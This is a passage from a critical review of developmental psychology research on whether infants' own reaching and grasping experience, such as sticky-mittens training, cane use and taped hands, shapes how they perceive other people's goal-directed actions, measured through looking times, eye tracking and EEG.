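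The Swedish infants were about two weeks older than those in some earlier studies, but it seems unlikely that they were too advanced to benefit. Before training, they spent less of their time reaching and grasping than either of the groups that Libertus and Needham trained. The amount of training may matter more. Parents reported an average of only about 90 minutes of mittens training, when ten minutes a day for two weeks would have been 140. But the results were the same when the researchers included only infants who had trained for at least an hour.

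The researchers watched only 14 families train, and did so over video. They acknowledge that home visits in earlier studies may have reminded parents to practise. They also mention that Swedish parents may play with their infants more slowly than American parents do. They cautiously propose a simpler explanation, which is that infants spend months moving their arms before they can reach, and two weeks of short sessions adds too little to make them reach sooner.

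Libertus, who ran the 2010 study, also worked on the Swedish one, so its result did not come only from sceptics. The Swedish study had 32 infants in each group, too few to rule out a small benefit, and the researchers say that their finding also needs to be replicated. Of the six samples made up of this one and the five independent samples in van den Berg and Gredebäck's review, two showed an immediate gain, one showed a delayed gain in grasping but not in reaching, and three showed no clear gain. These results are not good evidence that the mittens teach infants to reach.

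### How many studies show a change in looking?

The second claim appears to be much better supported. Van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed 17 studies that came after the first one and concluded that the effects on how infants perceive other people's actions are "clear and robust". They counted six independent samples with positive results.

One of the six, the 2019 study by Liu and colleagues with the ball that lights up when touched, trained no infants. Van den Berg and Gredebäck themselves write that these infants understood efficient reaching without sticky mittens, and the supplement to Liu and Almeida's pooled analysis lists all seven of the study's groups as untrained. The review mentions a meta-analysis combining these experiments with those of Skerry and colleagues, in which effects were larger after training. That is relevant, but it does not make the 2019 study another positive test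 of training. The correct count is five papers, the same five listed in the Swedish team's 2022 paper.

Only three of those five papers, one by Sommerville and colleagues and two by Gerson and Woodward, report that infants passed the object-switch test after training. The trained groups that passed had 15, 24 and 30 infants. Another 30 trained infants, whom Gerson and Woodward tested with new toys, did not pass. In the other two papers, Skerry and colleagues studied reaches over a barrier, and Bakker, Sommerville and Gredebäck measured brain activity in four-month-olds.

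Woodward was an author of all three papers. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Skerry and colleagues, a different group, found a training effect with a related test. But the "independent samples" in the review are different infants, not different laboratories, so they don't show that other laboratories can reproduce the effect with the object-switch test.

Neither the review nor Liu and Almeida's mega-analysis lists a direct replication of the 2005 experiment by several laboratories following the same plan, and neither covers replications of the claw result, which came from older infants. Large collaborations have studied related topics. For example, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) examined how toddlers anticipate what a person will do, but it did not test mittens or claws.

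### Pooling the original data

Liu and Almeida carried out a mega-analysis, pooling the data from individual infants. A simple count of positive papers would have given a strong result and a borderline one the same weight. They compared training with features of what the infants watch, to see which better predicts whether two- to four-month-olds respond to the goals and efficiency of other people's actions.

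Liu and Almeida screened 2,063 records, asked other researchers for unpublished work, and found nine eligible papers with 33 conditions, where a condition is one group of infants in one experiment. They obtained the original data for eight of these papers, covering 30 conditions and 650 infants. They do not name the missing paper in their supplement. It is probably Sommerville and colleagues' 2005 study, which was the starting point for their search but is not in their lists of analysed conditions. If so, the analysis omits the best-known evidence for the training effect.

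For each infant, the researchers subtracted looking time on the expected event from looking time on the unexpected one. The unexpected event was usually a reach for the new object or a needlessly arched reach. They then estimated how much each feature of an experiment added to this difference, allowing for the infants' ages and for likely similarities between groups from the same experiment or paper.

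The table shows selected results from the simpler of two Bayesian models in the supplement. The researchers did not transform the looking times, so the estimates are presumably in seconds. Given the model's assumptions, the true effect has a 90 percent probability of lying within the interval shown.

| Test | Feature | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-switch | Sticky mittens training | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.1 |
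| Object-switch | Unambiguous evidence of the goal | 3.4 | 0.6 to 6.5 |
| Object-switch | Toys change when the actor touches one | 2.3 | −1.2 to 6.6 |
| Reach over a barrier | Sticky mittens training | 1.8 | 0.3 to 3.3 |
| Reach over a barrier | Action has a visible effect on contact | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |

In the object-switch test, infants responded more strongly if they had seen evidence that separated the goal from its location, such as reaches for the same toy in different places. Training may have helped too, but the estimate is compatible with no effect. Liu and Almeida conclude that abstract features of the action influenced infants most: whether it had a visible effect on contact, and whether it gave clear evidence of the actor's goal. They take this as evidence that untrained infants fail because of the demands of the tests, not because they lack experience of reaching.

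The results support part of this conclusion, since features of the display clearly matter. But the evidence that they matter more than training is weaker, because the intervals for the two effects overlap a good deal. In the barrier test, training had a reliable effect, only slightly smaller than that of contact.

The estimates also rest on fewer experiments than one might expect from the total of 650. All 84 trained infants in the object-switch data came from Gerson and Woodward's two papers, including 30 whom the researchers tested with new toys. These 30 lower the average effect of training, although their results may only show that brief training doesn't generalise. The estimated effect of unambiguous evidence comes from three conditions with 60 infants in all. Twelve watched Luo's self-propelled box, and the other 48 took part in Woo et al.'s experiments over Zoom.

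In their main analysis, Liu and Almeida left out 31 infants whose data had an unusually large influence on the results. Fourteen of them were among the 36 infants in Luo's box experiments, so those experiments should carry less weight than their striking results suggest.

The supplement's second model accounts more fully for the fact that researchers who share one method often share others. Under this model, the interval for training in the object-switch test widens to between −4.5 and 6.7, and the interval for unambiguous evidence widens to between −3.7 and 13.6. The intervals in the barrier test also widen, and every estimate there becomes compatible with no effect. The researchers had reason to prefer the simpler model, because it fitted the data much better by their measure. Still, with eight papers it is hard to separate the effect of a single feature from the effects of other differences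 between laboratories.

Age provides a rough check on whether everyday practice matters, because a four-month-old has had more time than a two-month-old to bat at toys and sometimes catch hold of one. If it does, older infants might be expected to respond more strongly in both tests. In the simpler model, the estimated effect of an extra 30 days of age was about 1.6 seconds in the barrier test and −0.8 seconds in the object-switch test, and neither was reliably different from zero. However, age is a poor measure of practice, and two months is a short span for detecting a trend.

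### How large the effect on looking usually is

Sample size matters here because infants' responses to unexpected events are typically small. Kunin and colleagues found that infants from 3 to 12 months looked an average of 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, a standardised effect size of 0.29. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at an event that was visually new but expected than they had at the end of habituation or familiarisation.

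A rough calculation shows what this means for a training study. Suppose that 0.29 is infants' average preference divided by the standard deviation of their individual preferences. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold, researchers would need about this many infants in a single group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.29² ≈ 93

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent threshold and the 80 percent chance. To show that a trained group with this preference differs from an untrained group with none, researchers would need about twice as many infants in each group. If they tested a single group of 30, they would detect the preference only about a third of the time.

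Training studies have used groups of 15 to 30 infants. Either training has a larger effect than is typical in this research, or some of the published results are partly due to chance. A larger effect is possible, since Kunin and colleagues found that the response to unexpected events was stronger in studies of younger infants. But small groups also weaken the evidence that untrained infants have no preference, because they could easily fail to show a modest one.

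Researchers may also leave weak results unpublished. Kunin and colleagues tested for this in research on responses to unexpected events. One test suggested that it had happened to some extent, while another found no sign of it. Their conclusions are not independent of the mega-analysis, because their data include seven of its eight papers and Shari Liu worked on both.

One possible explanation of the mittens' effect is that training just gets infants interested in reaches, so they take in more of the display during habituation. Kunin and colleagues found that infants who habituated more strongly later responded more to visual novelty, but not to unexpectedness. Better attention during habituation might therefore lengthen looking at anything new in the test, including the arm's new path on new-side trials, but it would not obviously produce a preference for new-object trials. This argument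 against the explanation is indirect, because the pattern comes from many kinds of experiment and Kunin and colleagues were not studying training.

### If looking changes but reaching does not

Van den Berg and Gredebäck call it paradoxical that the evidence is stronger for training's effect on perception than for its effect on reaching, since the change in perception is supposed to depend on the change in reaching. They ask why infants would see other people's reaches differently after training if they are not learning to reach.

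This is hardest to reconcile with the motor simulation version of the own-experience account, if that version holds that infants understand a reach better as they get better at making one. It is easier to reconcile with Gerson and Woodward's version, because an infant might organise her action around a toy while wearing a mitten without becoming more skilled with her bare hand. She may even have become good at using the mitten, but the Swedish study could not have detected such skill, because the researchers did not record what infants did during training and tested them without Velcro.

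Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff also allow that training may work through the information infants gain by acting, and the findings fit more easily with this idea. Infants need very little skill to discover that a toy moves with the mitten, and a few minutes might be enough.

Studies with non-sticky mittens give some further support. Williams and colleagues found that infants who practised with them for 16 days touched toys more often than untrained infants did, whereas Skerry and colleagues found that three minutes with such mittens did not change how infants responded to other people's reaches. Practice without Velcro may therefore improve reaching but not perception, while a few minutes with Velcro may improve perception but not reaching. The comparison is not fair, though, because the lengths of practice differed so much.

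A general increase in attention to objects is a less likely explanation. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found little consistent evidence that training makes infants look more at toys. In Williams and colleagues' study, infants with sticky mittens looked at the toy 26 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those with non-sticky mittens.

The paradox may be partly an artefact of comparing different studies. Most experiments on looking trained infants for a few minutes and tested them straight away, while most experiments on reaching trained them for two weeks. Nobody would expect 200 seconds of practice to produce a skilled reach, so the absence of a motor effect in one kind of study is weak evidence about what happened in the other. A better test would measure both effects in the same infants. The Swedish team collected such data, using eye-tracking tasks on how infants predict actions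 and respond to their efficiency, but reported only the reaching results in its 2022 paper.

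## Motor skill and training in older infants

By ten months, most infants can reach for things easily, but they are still learning actions that take more than one step. When a woman pulls a tablecloth to bring a cup closer, for example, she touches the cloth but wants the cup, so an observer can't identify her goal just from what she touches. On the own-experience account, infants should start to understand this kind of action in other people at about the time they can do it themselves.

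### Pulling a cloth to get a toy

Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, adapted the object-switch test to a cloth-pulling task. Two cloths lay side by side, each with a toy at its far end. A woman repeatedly pulled one cloth towards her and picked up the toy. After the toys swapped places, she took hold of either the same cloth, which now held the other toy, or the other cloth, which now held the original toy. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when she took the same cloth, which suggests they understood that she pulled the cloth to get the toy. Ten-month-olds as a group showed no consistent preference.

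In a control condition, the toy sat beside the cloth instead of on it. The woman still pulled the cloth and then picked up the toy, but twelve-month-olds no longer treated the pull as aimed at the toy. So they had considered whether pulling the cloth could bring the toy closer, not just the order of the actions. The teleological account predicts this, because pulling the cloth is a means of getting the toy only if the toy moves with it.

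The ten-month-olds' results varied with their own skill. Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015), in *Shifting goals*, explain that those who were better at pulling a cloth to get a toy responded more to a change of toy, while less skilled infants responded more to a change of cloth. This is only a correlation, and the skill may not be mainly motor. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, points out that young infants who are physically able to pull a blanket still fail to use it to get a toy. They may lack the idea that pulling one thing will bring another. An infant who has recently had that idea could both use a cloth and understand someone else's use of one, without either ability producing the other.

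### Whole-hand and finger grips

Studies of different grips link perception to a more specific skill. Infants first pick things up with the whole hand, in a power grip. They can readily use a precision grip, between thumb and forefinger, at about eight to nine months, though some can do so much earlier than others. *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants’ Processing of Other People’s Manual Actions* (Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2026) describes an experiment in which Loucks and Sommerville tested whether ten-month-olds could use a precision grip to get something out of a narrow tube. Infants looked longer when an actor changed the shape of her grip, whether or not they could use the precision grip themselves. But only those who could use it looked longer when her new grip no longer suited the task.

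Daum and colleagues found a similar difference at six months. Infants who grasped with the thumb opposite the fingers looked longer when a hand's final grip on an object didn't fit the shape the hand had formed during the reach. Infants who grasped only with the palm did not look longer.

Loucks and Sommerville's two groups differed only in their response to whether the grip would work, which a general difference in alertness would not easily explain. However, an infant who can pinch things has also watched her own fingers do it many times and learned which objects she can pick up that way. Comparing infants by skill cannot separate this knowledge from the motor skill itself, or show that either causes the difference in looking. Van den Berg and Gredebäck regret that most research on this link in early infancy is descriptive or correlational.

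### Learning to use a cane

In *Experience matters*, Sommerville, Hildebrand and Crane (2008) divided 51 ten-month-olds into three groups. One group practised a new skill, using a cane to pull in rubber toys that were out of reach, and the experimenters showed them how to use the crook. The second group only watched an adult use the cane, and the third had no training.

All the infants then watched a researcher use one of two canes to pull in a toy. After the toys had changed places, she hooked either the same cane around the other toy or the other cane around the original toy. Only the infants who had used a cane looked longer when she went for the other toy. This preference was strongest in those who had become best at getting the toy, while those who had learned less responded at random.

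In the University of Washington's *Psychologists show experience may be the best teacher for infants* (2008), Sommerville suggests that to use a cane well, infants need to anticipate what will happen next, and that they then do the same when they watch somebody else. She compares them to a tennis player who learns to tell where the ball will go. But her explanation does not require infants to simulate the movement, since they could also learn what to expect by seeing what the cane does.

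The group that watched had seen a cane bring toys closer, so seeing this was apparently not enough. But as with the mittens, the comparison doesn't isolate motor experience, because an infant who pulls a cane also sees the toy move as she pulls and can then play with it.

### When training helps only some infants

Gerson and colleagues trained younger infants on the simpler cloth task, hoping that their success would vary more. They gave 48 eight-month-olds four attempts without help, five in which the experimenter first demonstrated the solution twice, and four more without help. They counted a pull as planful if the infant kept her eyes on the toy, pulled the cloth in one continuous movement and touched the toy within three seconds. Of the 48 infants, 25 were planful on at least three of the last four attempts.

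As a group, the trained infants showed no preference in the looking test. Preferences appeared only when the researchers divided the infants in half by how well they had learned. The more planful infants looked about 2.4 seconds longer when the woman took the cloth with the new toy, whereas the less planful ones looked about 2.7 seconds longer when she took the other cloth. This interaction was statistically significant (p < .001). The two halves were about equally attentive during training and the test, and they took about the same number of trials to habituate.

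Gerson and colleagues argue that infants learning a two-step action focus first on the tool and then on what they can get with it, and that they see other people's actions in the same way. If they are right, an infant who has practiced without success should be more likely than she was before to see the cloth itself as the goal of another person's action.

A second experiment with another 48 infants had two comparison groups. One watched an adult pull the cloth, in sessions as long as those of the infants who had practised. The other handled the cloths and toys separately. The infants who watched saw an average of 24 planful pulls, nearly four times as many as the infants who practised had made, but they showed no preference, regardless of how many pulls they had seen.

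The less planful infants were significantly more interested in the change of cloth than infants who had watched or only handled the materials (p = .03). The more planful infants' greater interest in the change of toy was not significant (p = .095). The experiment therefore gives better evidence that unsuccessful practice directs infants towards the cloth than that successful practice directs them towards the toy. When the more and less planful infants were considered together, those who had practised did not differ from those who had watched.

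The researchers chose which infants would practise and which would watch, but not how much each infant learned, so the contrast between more and less planful infants is still a correlation. The measure of skill also overlaps with what the test measures, because an infant counts as planful partly by looking at the toy instead of the cloth. An infant who already found toys more interesting than cloths might do well on both. Infants' planfulness before training did not predict how they responded in the test, which counts against this explanation. But when the researchers used the full range of scores instead of dividing the infants into two groups, planfulness before and after training together accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the infants' preferences.

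The comparison between practising and watching also does not fully separate the effects of movement from those of information. The infants who practised had also watched ten demonstrations, and they could repeat an action until they understood it, while those who only watched had to follow the adult's pace. Gerson and colleagues add that the training and the test took place in different rooms with different people. Infants may have learned something by watching but been unable to apply it in the new setting.

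A single session may also be too short for learning by watching. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* makes this point about infants' own tool use, since at home they watch people eat with spoons for months. In *The Roles of Observation and Manipulation in Learning to Use a Tool*, Somogyi, Ara and colleagues gave infants five minutes of training a week for six weeks. By 16 months, infants who had only watched an adult retrieve things with a rake had become better at using one, while those who had handled a rake and moved toys with it had not. The study measured infants' own skill, not how they saw other people's actions, and the infants who handled the rake were not shown what it was for. Still, it shows that older infants can learn from watching a tool in use, and that handling a tool does not necessarily teach them its purpose.

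### More benefit for less skilled infants

*Infant action understanding* (Chung, Filippi and Woodward, 2024) examined whether the benefit of training depends on what infants can do beforehand. Eighty nine-month-olds were randomly assigned to have cane training either before or after a test of how they understood someone else's use of a cane. The test was much like the one Gerson and Woodward had used with a claw. An experimenter put the crook of a red cane round one of two toys, and the infant then chose between them.

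Infants who had already trained chose the experimenter's toy 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who had not, which is close to chance. Infants were assigned to the groups at random, so something in the training session presumably caused this average difference. Both groups spent a similar share of the time looking at the experimenter and the toys, so the training did not simply direct more attention to the chosen toy.

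The effect of training depended on infants' earlier skills (interaction p = .010), which parents had reported on a questionnaire with items such as whether the infant pulled a string or cloth to get something attached to it. Among infants with lower scores, those who had trained chose the experimenter's toy more often than those who had not, but training made no clear difference for infants with higher scores. Among untrained infants, those with higher scores were more likely to choose the experimenter's toy (r = .36). Chung and colleagues conclude that training can make up for weaker skills, and may only remind more skilled infants of what they already know.

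An infant can start badly and learn quickly, so this does not directly contradict the earlier experiments, in which infants who had become skilled by the end of training benefited most. But Chung and colleagues also failed to replicate that earlier finding. How well infants used the cane after training did not predict which toy they chose.

Infants' success in using the cane did not matter, though it should have if they come to understand a cane by learning to control one. Chung and colleagues suggest several reasons. The experimenter gave infants the toy after every attempt, even a failed one, so they may have learned what the cane was for without mastering it. They may also have seen the training as a joint activity with the experimenter. Both explanations attribute the benefit of training mostly to what infants found out, and little of it to better control of their movements.

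A simpler possibility is that infants learned to expect a toy from the crook of a red cane. During training they had repeatedly received whichever toy was in the crook, and the experimenter used the same cane in the test. A group that watched someone else use the cane and then received the toys would help test this, but this experiment had no such group. It is therefore worse than the two earlier training experiments at separating motor experience from what infants see and learn, although its larger groups give better evidence of an average effect.

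### Taping infants' hands

Training always gives infants information as well as practice in moving. Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff instead stopped infants from making a movement they already knew. Restricting an infant's hands doesn't change what she knows about grips, so if she then watches a grasp differently, her motor system may be contributing at that moment. Adults do seem to be affected in this way, since their gaze reaches the target of someone else's grasp later when their own hands are bound.

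The 48 infants were 12 months old. Their hands were free for half of the trials, and for the other half, tape held each thumb alongside the first two fingers, under a thumbless mitten. An experimenter slowly moved her hand down the middle of a Y-shaped chute towards two balls or two cubes, one 4 centimetres across and the other 1 centimetre. She shaped her hand for either a power grip, which fitted the large object, or a precision grip, which fitted the small one. The researchers measured how much longer infants looked at the object that fitted the grip than at the other, before the hand turned towards either.

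Their main predictions failed. Infants had no overall preference for the object that fitted the grip, and taping their hands made no difference on average (p = .622). But the effect of taping depended on fine motor skill, which parents had rated on a questionnaire (p = .017). The more skilled an infant was, the more her preference for the fitting object fell when her hands were taped. This was mainly true when the experimenter used a precision grip (p = .032).

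The table shows what the published estimates imply for infants at different levels of skill. Each figure is the change in preference caused by taping the infants' hands, in percentage points of the time spent looking at the scene. A negative figure means infants looked relatively less at the fitting object when their hands were taped.

| Infant's fine motor score | Experimenter's power grip | Experimenter's precision grip |
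|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| Average | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| One standard deviation below average | +0.8 | +8.8 |

The fall for skilled infants is expected if they normally use their own ability to pinch when they watch someone else do it. The rise for less skilled infants is harder to explain, because taping should have had almost no effect on them if they have little motor knowledge of the grip. Modelling the effect as changing steadily with skill may exaggerate this rise, but the interaction depends on both ends of the skill range.

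Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff say that the results challenge both the view that perceiving actions depends entirely on performing them and the view that performing them has no effect on perception. They also accept that active motor processes may not be independent of what skilled infants have seen and learned. This design still deals with that problem better than training does, because earlier knowledge alone would not explain why the same infant looked differently once her hands were taped.

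Discomfort or distraction from the tape might explain the interaction, however. Infants looked at the scene for an average of about three seconds per trial in both conditions, so the tape doesn't seem to have distracted them in general, but it may have bothered infants with better finger skills more. The small object also always went with the precision grip, and infants may simply have liked looking at small things. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an overall preference for the fitting object, not a difference between more and less skilled infants, so the interaction needs replication.

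They suggest two changes that would make a repeat more informative. One is to add a condition in which infants wear tape that leaves them free to grasp, which would show whether wearing tape alone would change skilled infants' looking behavior. The other is to use identical cups, with either the handle or the round side facing the experimenter, so that the two grips would no longer be paired with objects of different sizes.

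## Eye movements and brain activity

In the object-switch test, researchers start timing the infant's looking only once the hand is on the toy. She can then compare what she sees with what she remembers, even if she expected nothing while the arm was moving. Researchers use an eye tracker to find out what infants expect during a reach. It records where an infant is looking at least 50 times a second. If she looks at the bear before the hand gets there, she has predicted where the reach will end. Psychologists call this predictive gaze.

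Predictive gaze can show that an infant had an expectation before the action ended, but it demands more of her. de Klerk, Southgate and Csibra (2016), in *Predictive action tracking without motor experience in 8-month-old infants*, point out that she has to stop watching the movement and quickly look somewhere else. She could expect the hand to go to the bear and still be too slow, or too interested in the hand, to look at the bear in time.

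Looking ahead to a goal can also be interpreted in more than one way. In a 2006 experiment by Falck-Ytter and colleagues, 12-month-olds looked at a container before a person's hand brought an object to it, but six-month-olds did not. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues pointed out in *Infants’ perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) that the hand always took the same path to the same goal, so the older infants might have predicted that the person would put the object in the container, or just that the hand would keep going the same way.

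### Predicting a grasp and making one

In *Looking Ahead*, Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues (2013) describe a study by Kanakogi and Itakura (2011) that compared infants' predictions of a reach with the infants' own reaching. Infants of six, eight and ten months looked at an object before a hand reached it, but four-month-olds did not. The older infants did not look ahead when the back of the hand faced the object or a mechanical claw approached it. Infants began to predict grasps at about the time they could grasp with one hand instead of two.

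This fits the own-experience account, but Ambrosini and colleagues raise two problems. The video showed only one object and a hand filmed from above, so infants could have worked out where the hand was going from its direction alone. One-handed grasping is also a poor measure of progress, because about 40 percent of four-month-olds already reach with one hand.

Ambrosini and colleagues therefore made the shape of the hand a clue to its target. They tested 11 infants at each of six, eight and ten months, and 11 adults. In their videos, a woman reached for one of two balls, one large and one small, placed 10 centimetres apart. In half of the videos she shaped her hand early in the reach, for a whole-hand grasp of the large ball or a precision grip on the small one. In the other half she kept her fist closed and only touched the ball. The movement took about two seconds.

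When six-month-olds saw a whole-hand grasp, their eyes reached the large ball an average of 267 milliseconds before the hand did. When they saw a precision grip, their eyes reached the small ball 37 milliseconds after the hand. Ten-month-olds' eyes reached the ball before the hand for both grips. Eight-month-olds reacted sooner to a shaped hand than to a fist, but their eyes did not reliably reach the small ball before the hand.

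The infants then picked up five objects themselves, and the researchers counted how many fingers they used. Infants who used fewer fingers on the small objects benefited more from seeing the woman's precision grip. Finger use explained about 28 percent of the variation in this benefit, and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for age. For whole-hand grasps, which nearly all infants of these ages can make, the relationship was not quite statistically significant.

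The researchers measured the benefit by comparing each infant's response to the shaped hand with her response to the fist, so the benefit doesn't just reflect skilled infants being quicker or more alert. But the result is a correlation in 32 infants, and like the earlier studies of grips, it can't separate the effect of motor skill from that of what infants have learned by using it.

### When the toys change places

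Cannon and Woodward (2012) adapted the object-switch test for eye tracking. Eleven-month-olds saw a hand reach from the left of the screen and grasp one of two toys, three times in a row. The toys then swapped places, and the hand reached again but stopped before it turned towards either toy. According to Ganglmayer and colleagues, infants tended to look at the new location of the toy the hand had grasped. Infants who watched a claw did not predict its goal. This was strong evidence for the own-experience account, because infants seemed to use a goal to predict a human action but not a mechanical one.

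Other results were less consistent. Also in 2012, Daum and colleagues showed infants an animated fish that swam behind a screen towards one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, nine- and 12-month-olds expected the fish to take its old path. Only three-year-olds and adults consistently expected it to go to its old goal. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward found that eight-month-olds predicted the goal of a person's reach, but only after practising a reach themselves. In related experiments, 21-month-olds predicted the goal on the first test trial but not the second, and two-year-olds didn't consistently predict either the goal or the old location.

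Ganglmayer and colleagues tried to find out why the hand and the fish produced different results. They ran five experiments in one laboratory with 144 infants aged 12 months. They started with Daum's fish and changed the videos step by step to match Cannon and Woodward's as closely as possible. Those videos were not available, so for the last experiment they filmed new ones with the same kinds of toys, a green frog and a red ball. The table shows where infants looked after the toys swapped places.

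| What the infants watched | Number of infants | Looks to the old place | Looks to the old toy in its new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish that swims behind a screen | 24 | 51 | 28 |
| Fish in full view | 24 | 47 | 37 |
| Hand with animated toys | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| The same, with the original study's timing | 32 | 83 | 36 |
| Hand with real toys, close copy of the original | 32 | 66 | 44 |

In every experiment, infants looked more often at the old place. The hand did not help them predict the goal, as about 63 percent of looks went to the old place in the three experiments with a hand, compared with about 60 percent in the two with a fish.

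A second laboratory showed both a reaching hand and an animated pig to thirty-four 11-month-olds, 35 children aged about two and a half, and 35 adults. The 11-month-olds predicted that the pig would take its old path, but showed no reliable preference with the hand. Ganglmayer and colleagues pooled the results from all 178 infants in the two laboratories and found a small to moderate tendency to predict the old path.

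These experiments cast serious doubt on Cannon and Woodward's result, but the evidence that infants predict the path of a hand is weaker than the pooled result suggests. In the closest replication, infants looked reliably more often at the old place only when the researchers counted every look separately (p = .036), even though several could come from the same infant. The preference was not reliable when they compared each infant's average scores (p = .13). It was also not reliable on Cannon and Woodward's own measure, where an average of 44 percent of looks went to the old toy. A rough calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about 30 to 58 percent, so these infants may still have slightly preferred the goal.

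Adults also looked at the old place when they watched the hand, even though they presumably understand why someone reaches for a ball. When they watched the pig, they looked first towards its old goal. Ganglmayer and colleagues acknowledge that a hand filmed from above, with no person in view, may be too abstract. Adults in an earlier study by Pfundmair and colleagues did predict the goals of both a hand and a claw, so it is unclear what this task measures in adults.

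Failure to predict a goal in this task is therefore weak evidence that infants don't encode one. They may remember that the hand took the frog, but rely on the hand's usual path when they have to guess quickly. Ganglmayer and colleagues cite experiments in which children predicted an agent's goal after seeing the goal change position occasionally. Those changes are much like the evidence that helped Woo and colleagues' three-month-olds tell an object from its location.

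The replication also did not test the difference between hands and claws, because no infant in it saw a claw. But Cannon and Woodward's comparison depends on their infants having predicted the hand's goal, so the claw result cannot support any theory until the hand result is replicated.

### One set of pupils, seven analyses

Pupils widen soon after an event that requires mental effort, so a change in pupil size might show whether an infant reacts when a hand sets off in a new direction or when it reaches a new toy. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, gave seven teams the same recordings from 30 nine-month-olds, and each team used its own method of analysis.

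Sirois and colleagues first showed infants a hand that started between a toy elephant and a ball and repeatedly moved to one of them. They then showed Woodward's two test events, an entirely familiar event, and one in which both the toy and the path were new. This design better separates the effect of the toy from that of the path, because an infant who cares about the toy should look longer at a new one whichever way the hand goes.

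Infants looked about equally long at all four events. Where they looked depended on the hand's path, but not clearly on which toy the hand took. During the first second of a test video, they tended to look towards the side where the hand had gone before, and then they followed the hand.

This failure to replicate Woodward's result is not very informative. Infants looked as long at the event they had seen many times as at the event in which everything had changed, so their looking times provided no evidence that they noticed any change. Each infant also saw each test event only once, whereas Woodward's infants saw each one three times.

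The seven analyses of pupil size were inconclusive. Two teams found no significant effects, and the other five found different patterns. Researchers analysing pupil size have to choose a baseline, when to look for a change, and how to discard poor data. One team, for example, used the half-second before the video as its baseline and looked for changes one to three seconds into the video. Sirois and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the choice of baseline and to how much data each team kept. A reported pupil response to a change of goal therefore deserves caution unless the researchers chose their analysis in advance or showed that other reasonable choices give the same result.

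### Predicting a step before walking

De Klerk and colleagues tested infants' predictions of an action they often see but cannot do. They showed 24 eight-month-olds, none of whom could walk, videos of another infant's legs stepping on a treadmill. After 1.5 seconds, a grey panel hid the legs for 0.4 seconds. The legs then reappeared either in the right position for the time that had passed or in a position 0.3 to 0.5 seconds out. The video then froze, and the researchers timed how long the infants looked at the still picture.

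Infants looked longer after the mistimed steps (p = .022), so they must have kept track of the legs while these were hidden. They showed no such difference when the videos were upside down. De Klerk and colleagues conclude that infants can predict a movement without having made it, perhaps because they have watched so many people walk. However, the difference between the upright and upside-down results was not statistically significant (p = .144), so the evidence that having watched people walk mattered is weaker.

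This result is limited as evidence about reaching for two reasons. Legs on a treadmill have no destination, so the infants predicted a movement rather than a goal. They also had some relevant motor experience, because infants who can't walk still kick, with a rhythm similar to walking. The result suggests that infants can predict actions they can't perform, but they may still do so by drawing on similar movements of their own.

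### Signals from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity in an infant's brain through sensors on the scalp. Researchers use it to measure the mu rhythm, a regular oscillation over the areas of the brain that control movement and register touch. In infants, de Klerk and colleagues measured this rhythm at six to nine cycles a second. It weakens when a person moves, and often when she watches somebody else move, so researchers treat a weaker rhythm as a sign of motor activity. Because a similar rhythm at the back of the head changes with visual attention, they also have to check that the weakening occurs over the movement and touch areas.

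In 2009, Southgate and colleagues found that the mu rhythm of nine-month-olds could weaken before a reach began, once the infants had seen the reach a few times. Their motor areas were apparently responding to a reach they expected, since there was no movement yet to copy.

Southgate and Begus (2013) then studied actions that infants cannot perform, using a claw and a self-propelled object. De Klerk and colleagues cite the results as evidence that infants' motor systems are involved in predicting such actions too, but they point out that the design did not separate the goal of an action from its path. Infants may have been predicting only where the claw or object would move, so the results do not show that they saw it as having a goal.

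De Klerk and colleagues looked for the same kind of activity with their stepping videos. They tested 39 eight-month-olds but got enough clean recordings from only 16. While the panel hid the legs, the rhythm over the brain's leg area was weaker for upright steps than for upside-down ones (p = .008), but it did not differ over the hand area or at the back of the head. This suggests that infants used leg movements they could already make, such as kicking, to keep track of the steps. However, the difference arose because the rhythm grew stronger for upside-down steps, and for upright steps it was no weaker than at baseline. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

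The P400 is a change in voltage towards the back of the head about 400 milliseconds after an infant sees something. It can differ between actions that are directed at something and similar ones that are not. Bakker, Sommerville and Gredebäck found that training with sticky mittens changed the P400 in four-month-olds. Their result is useful because it doesn't depend on how long infants choose to look. But the back of the head is associated more with vision than with movement, so the result suggests that training can change how infants process the sight of an action, but doesn't show that motor activity causes the change.

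### What the motor activity is for

If infants understand a reach by motor simulation, activity in their motor areas produces their understanding of its goal. Csibra proposes instead that infants understand the goal first, and that this understanding leads to the motor activity, which helps them predict the rest of the movement.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. An infant who can pinch should predict someone else's pinch better whether her own movements help her find the goal or only help her work out when and where the fingers will arrive. The correlations found by Kanakogi and Itakura and by Ambrosini and colleagues therefore don't favor either explanation. The experiment in which tape on infants' hands affected how skilled infants watched a grasp doesn't either, because tape could interfere with a prediction after the infant has found the goal.

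Cannon and Woodward's comparison, if it holds up, supports the view that infants read a goal through their own motor activity. Infants can grasp but can't move the way a claw does, and they predicted only the hand's goal. However, Csibra's view also allows for this result if infants saw no reason to think the claw had a goal.

Southgate and Begus's result is harder to explain if infants find a goal by activating a motor program for the same movement, since they have no program for moving like a claw or a self-propelled object. Csibra's view predicts the result, because an observer who can't perform an action may instead use one of her own actions that would have a similar effect. A supporter of the own-experience account could reply that this is how infants extend their knowledge of grasping to unfamiliar agents. To answer this, researchers would need to show that infants had identified the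 goal before their motor areas became active.

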